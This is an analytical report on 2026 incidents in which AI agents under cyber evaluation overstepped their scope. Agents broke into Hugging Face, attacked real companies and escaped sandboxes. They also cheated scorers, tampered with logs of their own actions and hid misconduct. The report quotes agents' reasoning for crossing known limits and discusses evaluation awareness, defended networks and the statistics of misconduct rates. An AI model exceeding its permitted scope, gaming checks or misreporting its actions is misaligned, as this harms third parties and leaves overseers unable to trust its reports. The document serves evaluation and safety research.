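These agents refused because of ethical concerns or the limits of their task, not because they lacked the skill. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. No agent warned a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, others saw no way to do it, and some raised the problem on the message board instead. Giving agents a simple way to report problems would remove one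 of these obstacles.

### Did agents want the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and METR disagree about the main motive for the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer, which they had misjudged.

Within hours of founding the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could have submitted correct ones without an answer key. But they had read the paper on the benchmark, which describes a further check on how an agent obtained the flag. Jingxuan He, one of the benchmark's developers, told Bloomberg that his team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*).

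METR understands that OpenAI did not use this check, so a correct flag would have passed however the agent obtained it. The agents still spent days looking for ways around the check, and some tampered with records of their own actions. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, according to OpenAI, this did not improve their scores.

METR used agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

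| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 were interested in both the scorer and solutions or records (97 + 89 − 100), so these counts hardly settle the dispute. METR's analysis agents also judged the main motive to be interest in the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and interest in solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent could read records of earlier attempts to find a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged them.

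The sequence of events is better evidence for METR's view. Many agents already had the correct flag and believed no legitimate solution existed, so stolen answers would not have solved the problem they thought they had. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the incident mathematically, also emphasises their belief about the scorer. Still, the 100 agents joined a break-in already under way, and those that started searching for Hugging Face credentials may have had other reasons.

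The reason the agents broke into Hugging Face affects which precautions would help. If they were looking for solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the reason to break in. If they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, they might have attacked Hugging Face anyway. In that case, an accurate description of the scoring might have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI would have received many false passes because the agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out.

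### Three ways to read the evidence

The causes above support three views of what went wrong, which lead to different predictions. The fault may lie mainly in the tests, in what the models learned, or in the agents' willingness to cross limits they recognised.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A badly specified test | Agents stay within bounds when the task is solvable and its scope is clear, and different models react similarly to the same faults |
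| A learned disposition | Models with different training behave differently on the same test, and overstepping increases when training rewards it |
| Knowing disregard of limits | Agents recognise a limit in their reasoning and cross it anyway, even when the target appears real |

Bad test design clearly contributed to the incidents, since impossible tasks dominated the message board and a clearer scope restrained Astra. But it cannot fully explain them, because AISI's agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. AISI does not say how many runs this happened in, and the tasks were still hard. *BAITBENCH* adds evidence that agents may cheat even when a shortcut is optional.

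Models also react very differently to the same faults. The security company Gray Swan tested a range of them on 25 scenarios that offered chances for reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Differences in training are the most likely reason, although differences in ability could contribute.

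A learned disposition explains this variation, and the experiment with Hacker-Opus shows that training can create one. Most of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 involved no unsanctioned action, so the disposition seems to be a tendency that some conditions strengthen.

The evidence that agents knowingly disregarded limits comes mostly from what they wrote. In small samples of transcripts, METR found that agents often described their own conduct as unintended. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents in *BAITBENCH* often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real,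 then attacked it.

In the reproduction of the July incident, agents rarely expressed reservations during the task, but when asked afterwards, they admitted that they had cheated and that it was wrong. These admissions are weaker evidence that the agents knew this at the time, because the question itself can prompt a judgement they had not made before. Claude's breaches at Irregular are also less clear, since Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* attributes them to Claude's false belief that every system it could reach was in scope.

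Training can produce a model that recognises a limit but gives more weight to the score, so an agent can have a learned tendency to exceed its task and also know that it is disregarding a limit. This explanation fits the July evidence better than bad test design alone. Solvable tasks and clear instructions should therefore make incidents less frequent, but operators should not expect them to prevent every incident.

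Experiments that change one condition at a time could show how much each cause contributes. *The Troy Moment* (2026) keeps an impossible task the same while varying whether agents see others taking the shortcut, whether they face punishment, whether someone claims to authorise them and how the instructions are worded. If agents stop more often under one condition, the difficulty of the task cannot be the reason, because it has not changed.

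## Why success on a test network may not mean success against a defended one

Evaluators mostly measure hacking ability on networks that nobody defends, so the scores can overstate what an agent would achieve against a company with working defences. The tests also limit the agent's budget, tools and help, which can make the scores too low. Nobody knows how large either error is, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

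### What makes a test network easier

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network with a 32-step attack, is easier than a real network in four ways.

- AISI's experts put the weaknesses there and, as AISI explained in July 2026, arranged them in a chain. A route to the end therefore certainly exists.
- The agent starts with access to the network.
- The range has no active defenders and no defensive tools.
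- An agent loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm.

After Mythos Preview completed the range in April, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Planted flaws can make models look equally good. The Next Web reports that in Booz Allen's tests, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine models tested on a real, unseen flaw in a large production library scored zero. One flaw is a small sample, and other agents, including GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests, have found many real ones.

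Starting access matters more for some attackers than for others. If an agent could break in from outside a quarter of the time and then take over the network 60 per cent of the time, it would succeed in 15 per cent of attacks. An attacker who already had an employee's password could skip the break-in and succeed 60 per cent of the time.

An agent on an undefended test network can scan every machine and try thousands of passwords because setting off alarms has no consequences. Its transcript shows how noisy it is when it has no reason to avoid detection. It might work more quietly if its operator told it to stay hidden, but its score on an undefended network doesn't show how well it would avoid detection.

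### How detection changes the odds

Suppose an agent completes an undefended range with probability s. The attack has n steps, and at each step defenders have a probability d of catching the agent and expelling it. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes unnoticed with probability

s(1 − d)ⁿ

AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If that 60 per cent rate holds when there are no defenders, and defenders have a 5 per cent chance of expelling the agent at each of 32 steps, it would finish without being expelled about 12 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12). An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would still have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.88²⁰).

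| Chance of expulsion at each step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 12% | 92% |
| 10% | 2% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

The detection rates are invented, but they show how much a small change can matter over a long attack. Raising the chance of expulsion at each step from 5 to 10 per cent cuts a single attempt's success rate by more than four fifths.

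Defenders can also learn. Suppose a failed first attempt leads them to watch more closely, and the chance of expulsion rises from 5 to 10 per cent for the other 19 attempts. The attacker's overall chance of success falls from 92 to about 40 per cent. If the defenders instead find and close the hole that the agent used, the attacker's chance may fall much further.

The 92 per cent figure is also correct only if every attempt has the same 12 per cent chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds against 12 per cent of networks and never against the rest. Its average success rate would be the same, but 20 attempts on one network would be no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker would do better to try 20 different companies, so a weakly defended company has reason to worry even if nobody has singled it out.

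In a real network, the chance of detection also varies from step to step. A scan of the whole network is easy to notice, while a login with a valid password may look like ordinary work. If the steps that are easiest to detect come early, an agent that gets through them unnoticed has a better chance than the formula gives.

### Tests with defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking AI agent on the same test networks with and without a defender. The defenders were also AI agents, which secured machines, watched for intruders and responded while the attacker worked.

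The tests covered three arrangements of defending agents. In the first, a single agent ran on a machine that the attacker would probably have to pass through. In the second, each machine had its own agent. In the third, one agent had full control of every machine and could apply the same security settings to all of them at once.

| Range | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source range, 6 machines | All flags captured | None, with the best arrangement |
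| Open-source range, 30 machines | All flags captured | None, with the best arrangement |
| Commercial range, military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines taken over | None |
| Commercial range, company scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken over | About 6, and progress three times slower |

Detection alone was not enough to stop the attack. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did and removed malware that Opus had left in place. But the smaller model did not replace the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

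The defenders fixed weaknesses as well as monitoring for attacks, so these results do not isolate the effect of monitoring. On the open-source ranges, they finished their initial work on the machines within the first 15 minutes of a 60-minute session. Some attacks may have failed only because the weakness was already gone. Company security teams also rarely have an agent ready from the start with full control of every machine.

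Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in AI security and cyber ranges. The preprint dates from April 2026, and attackers have improved since. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defenders will improve at the same rate because both sides can use the same models, but that holds only for organisations that deploy an AI defender.

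AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which an AI agent attacked a staging copy of the institute's research platform, with the same detection systems as the live version. The agent started with the access of an ordinary researcher. It combined five steps to reach other users' work and data through a misconfiguration that nobody had known about. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens.

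A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials. In the earlier formula, d was zero for a customer relying on the basic system and higher for a customer with the advanced one. AISI's own security staff took part in the exercise, so it did not test whether they would have stopped an unexpected intruder.

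### Zero Energy had strong locks and no guards

The strongest published result on a hardened network comes from Zero Energy, the AISI range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. In April, AISI had said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has much better technical protection than The Last Ones, but nobody responds when it is attacked.

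The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range. According to Help Net Security, the simulated company has three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines, for general business, management and research. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, reserves one workstation for administrators and runs endpoint protection software, which tries to block attacks on each machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

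AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Besides the router error that gave the agents a head start, several features made the range easier than a well-run company network.

- It had no security team and no automated incident response.
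- AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services.

The absence of a defensive response matters more for a slow agent than for a fast one. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that defenders had a 10 per cent chance per hour of noticing and expelling the intruder. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median successful run, 42.6 hours, would go unnoticed about 1 per cent of the time (0.9^42.6). For GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure is about 20 per cent, and for its fastest run, 57 per cent. Both models have a perfect score on the undefended range, but the faster one could be far more dangerous to a company that monitors its network.

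Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they react in time.

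However, Haigh notes that the Zero Energy range may be more secure than many companies' live networks. It had no old, forgotten systems and no real users who might click on a malicious link. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. That seems reasonable for companies without continuous monitoring, since an agent that defeats good technical protection should also defeat weaker protection. For companies that do monitor their networks, the range provides little evidence either way.

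The distinction also affects how well Zero Energy fits the definition of the Critical level, because OpenAI's wording does not specify whether a "hardened" target must have a security team as well as good technical protection.

### Budgets, harnesses and impossible tasks

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". A capable attacker could give an agent several advantages it lacks in a test.

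More tokens are the simplest of these. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. If that amount were five steps, an agent that reached step 15 with 10 million tokens would need 100 million to reach step 20 and a billion to reach step 25. A test that caps tokens can therefore greatly underestimate an agent's ability, but each further step takes an attacker more tokens than the last.

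A better harness can raise an agent's score without more computing power. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which attackers improved an agent's ability by over 40 per cent within a fixed computing budget. A person can also help an agent get past a point where it is stuck. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

Groups of agents can divide up a network and share what they find, as they did in the July intrusion. For their commercial ranges, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a team of attacking agents that could communicate, because the agents could then coordinate across different parts of the network. They also cite ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that outperformed nine of ten human participants in testing the security of a university network of 8,000 machines. The network was real, but comparing ARTEMIS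 with other testers does not show how it would perform against defenders trying to expel it.

Safety precautions can lower scores too. According to Mathur, AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests without internet access. This is the right choice for tests this dangerous, but it means agents cannot look up documentation or download tools.

Refusals also lower scores, and closely related models can differ in what they refuse. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for security work carried it out.

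Impossible tasks lower every model's score. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks. If 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, as the benchmark's developers estimate, it succeeded on 25 to 29 per cent of the rest. Comparisons between models are still valid because all of them face the same impossible tasks, but a statement such as "the model fails five times in six" is misleading because it counts those tasks as failures.

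### When the agent cheats

When an agent cheats, its result is hard to score. NIST explains that agents are especially likely to cause this problem because they can run code, which gives them many unintended ways to complete a task.

When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

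METR could treat these attempts in three ways. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows the agent's success rate under each treatment, next to METR's actual estimates for Sol's 50 per cent horizon.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 30% (3 of 10) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
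| Discarded | 50% (3 of 6) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% (7 of 10) | over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates for Sol range from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, a factor of about 24, although they are based on the same model and the same attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

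METR usually counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for the resulting estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

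METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible fallback, but it makes an outside evaluation depend partly on the developer's own figures.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 14 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that the details of training matter more than ability.

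AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating. Because the model may have missed cases, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Asking the agents directly was unreliable, since they did not always admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either.

AISI staff read transcripts for signs of cheating before the institute publishes a capability score. As far as they know, no successful cheat has inflated a published result. This review makes the published scores more trustworthy, but reviewers can miss cheating, and AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Reading transcripts also takes time, which evaluators may lack when a developer is about to release a model.

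In hacking tests, some forms of cheating demonstrate the ability the test is meant to measure. An agent that breaks into the evaluation software has found and exploited a weakness in a real system, whereas one that copies a published solution has shown little about what it could do to a new target. A real attacker has no assigned scope, so counting the break-in as a plain failure understates the threat.

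In one of AISI's tests, for example, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible, and the agent kept looking for other ways to succeed. It ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure. A score of zero would have been correct but would have left out the most important result. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the score the agent earned within the rules separately from any rule-breaking, and describing what the agent managed to do.

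### What the Hugging Face intrusion adds

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents can break into a working company's production systems, which removes one doubt about range scores. Hugging Face had live customers and people who responded to attacks. The defenders detected the attack and expelled the agents, but the agents were still downloading private source code about 44 hours after the attack began.

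The intrusion does not show how often such attacks succeed. Even if it were one fair trial that succeeded, the Wilson interval used earlier for range scores would run from 21 to 100 per cent. It was not a fair trial, because about 700 agents took part and they already had working access tokens for Hugging Face. The public also mainly hears about such attacks when they succeed, while a company that blocks an agent at the first step may never know what it stopped.

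The intrusion also shows that a model that fails a hard test can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet a Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating a known method. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the intrusion, so the incident does not show how the models that solved Zero Energy would do against defenders. To estimate a success rate for any of these models, researchers would need to count every outside system its agents tried to enter, including those they failed to enter.

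## Why behaviour in a test may not match behaviour in use

An operator needs to know how often an agent will try something forbidden in ordinary work, as well as what it is capable of. The tests behind the 2026 incidents are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic had all told their agents to break into something, with the cyber classifiers off. When a programmer uses the same model at work, the classifiers are on, the model has a long set of standing instructions from the developer, and the job rarely involves an attack.

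### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI's preliminary finding is that its product setup could cut attacks on outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, compared with the short, generic instructions it gives research models. The product setup consists of a harness and a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session).

OpenAI measured this hundredfold cut on its own product and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. One passage of its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness and another to the Codex harness. Without the rates, a hundredfold cut could mean a fall from 50 to 0.5 per cent or from 1 to 0.01 per cent. Among 20,000 agents, the first would leave 100 attacking outside systems and the second would leave two.

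The direction of the result is plausible, since one sentence about scope had a large effect on Astra in AISI's simulation. The result suggests that the July runs overstate how often a customer's agent would attack outsiders. But it also means that much of the agent's restraint comes from text the harness gives the model, which a company that builds its own harness may leave out.

OpenAI also offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs that OpenAI tried it on. Such a reviewer can stop an action, while the system prompt affects whether the agent attempts it.

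### Small changes in what the agent reads

In an alignment assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) tested individual cues on transcripts of its own breaches. The researchers returned to a point in a transcript, edited the text the model saw and had it continue from there many times. They added different kinds of warning for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company.

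| Text added | Continuations that acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner on the system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Information about permission made a difference, but more proof that the company was real had almost no effect, because the model already treated it as real and assumed the exercise covered it. Most of the remaining 23 per cent only read pages or data.

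An instruction also works better when the agent has just read it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of continuations when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. The original run had 1,881 actions, so a limit stated once at the start may have lost most of its effect long before the agent did any damage. Repeating the limit before each risky action should work better.

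Agents also need a way to abandon a broken task. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, and it then went looking on the internet. In replays that offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding the target gone. In a fourth breach, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. The model later broke into an unrelated organisation's machine.

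These percentages apply only to the moments Anthropic chose to replay. Each replay also began with a long record of the agent's earlier conduct, which may have made further misconduct more likely than in a fresh session.

### Agents that treat the world as fictional

The company and victims in a capture-the-flag exercise are invented, so an agent may reasonably treat what it encounters there as fictional. *Instrumental Choices*, a 2026 paper on agents' propensities, points out that when a test asks a model to imagine a situation or play a character, a model that misbehaves may only be following the implied script.

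In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. It showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly read the result that way for only 1 per cent of its actions.

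Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the target was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its malicious package. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of continuations both before and after the change. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload, although in 22 per cent of continuations the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

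Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation explains little of its conduct, because signs of a real system changed its mind but did not restrain it. Anthropic suspects that training contributed, since many training tasks take place on mock websites and may incline models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one such task, Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a sandbox anyway and paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card.

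AISI cannot say when the agents in its incident understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. The agent that attacked an open-source project had apparently mistaken it for part of the exercise, but LobsterBlog quotes reasoning from the incident that includes the conclusion "GitHub is genuinely real".

An agent's answers about whether its actions might affect real systems may change during a task. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model this question. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers, but by action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent. The model also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when told that its reply was a private note.

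### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it infers that someone is checking. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI found evidence of this in 2025. After they trained models to avoid covert rule-breaking, the models did it much less but mentioned more often that they were being tested. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from recognising the test.

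*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more recent, small experiment. Models did a task that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

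A tester who saw only the 7 per cent would not know that Fable 5.2's rate was almost five times as high without the line. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The line may also have prompted the model to behave well, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

Robot tests provide similar but less clear evidence. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in conversation and in control of simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The episodes in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways, such as having more obvious hazards. In one episode, however, a model wrote that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that the evaluation probably called for the hazardous action and carried it out.

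A model that recognises a test can also do worse in it than in ordinary use. On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six models behaved in a test called "Respect warnings" and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

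The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases. What they thought the test measured made a large difference.

| Model's guess about the purpose of the test | Attempts that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it heeds warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists prompt injection | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

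A warning that arrives in a tool result can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, so a model that suspects an injection test has a reason to ignore it. The researchers note that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that removing evaluation awareness always reveals worse behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that evaluators report what models thought a test was for, as well as how often they noticed they were being tested.

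A model's awareness of being tested is hard to measure. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of this awareness and noted that the model did not always put it into words, so a search of written reasoning will miss cases. For later models, Anthropic also had an investigator examine the model's internal activity. The investigator found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

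Those figures come from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, who objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection is sound, because a reader who doesn't know the direction and size of the effect cannot tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down, or by how much.

Comparisons between developers are even less reliable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, found that model rankings could change depending on which model had produced the examples of ordinary use. It also found that a prompt that detects awareness well in one model can do no better than chance in another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures in open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

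OpenAI expects the problem to grow. According to Infobae, the company found that each generation of models recognises tests more easily, for example from inconsistent tool results or obstacles that look planted. A test that was realistic enough for one model may therefore be useless for its successor, even if it uses real conversations with the names removed.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent behaves well in every run of a realistic test. If its true rate of misconduct is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no incident in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

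p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 test runs produce no incidents, the true rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean about 10,000 incidents in a million runs.

| Independent runs without an incident | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Incidents in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
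| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A small test will also usually miss a rare fault. If an agent attacks an outsider once in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has only a 26 per cent chance of showing an attack (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Larger tests are expensive when runs are long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million.

The formula holds only if someone notices every incident. If reviewers catch only half of them, 300 clean runs are consistent with a rate of about 2 per cent. Anthropic's first review found three breaches but missed the one from January, because its search for runs with possible internet access overlooked a set of transcripts.

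### Runs that influence one another

Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, as did one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the rate on this evaluation would be about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and about 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the runs were not independent, because agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left on GitHub. AISI's public report does not give the number of runs affected, out of the nine. At the extreme, one agent could have gone out of bounds by itself, and the other eight only because of what it left behind. Setting those eight aside would leave 1 run in 35, the same count as for Sol. The Sol run also used a token left behind by another company's agent, so it may not have been independent either.

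Statisticians can allow for this by estimating how many independent runs a dependent set is worth. For a group of n runs in which any two outcomes have correlation ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between runs were 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), 43 runs would provide about as much information as eight independent runs, and the interval for Mythos 5 would widen to roughly 5 to 55 per cent. The same adjustment applies to clean records. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the repeats always end the same way, they provide only as much information as 30 independent runs, and a clean record does not rule out a true rate of nearly 10 per cent.

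OpenAI's July runs were far more closely linked to one another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not all decide independently to do so. METR examined 30 randomly chosen transcripts from agents on the message board and found that nine of those agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinator, directly or through other agents. Four of the seven runs behind Anthropic's breaches used Opus 4.7, and all four ran the same exercise and breached the same company.

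Decisions within a run can depend on one another. When Anthropic replayed the moment when its research model had recognised a real company and stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. If each decision mostly repeated the last, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

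### One task cannot give a general rate

AISI's counts come from one evaluation on two cyber ranges, so even independent runs would give a rate only for that setting. Anthropic's simulations after the breaches show how much a rate can vary with the scenario. One was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Another consisted of ordinary programming and data work that an agent could finish only by crossing a sandbox boundary. The last was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

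| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in ordinary work | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise but somewhat less safe in ordinary work. In the Hugging Face scenario, all five models look perfect. An automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct, so none of the figures is a forecast of behaviour in use. In the hacking exercise, every model that did severe harm had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

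The middle column shows that most of the models tried to get out of the sandbox when they could not finish a programming task otherwise, even though the tasks did not ask for an attack. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's view that this kind of misconduct is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

Estimating a general rate requires the rate for each kind of task and each kind's share of real work. Suppose Mythos 5 oversteps in 21 per cent of tasks like AISI's. Such tasks would produce 21 incidents per million jobs if they made up one in 10,000 of its jobs, and 2,100 if they made up one in 100. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its hacking exercise arise in use, so it cannot make this calculation for its own models.

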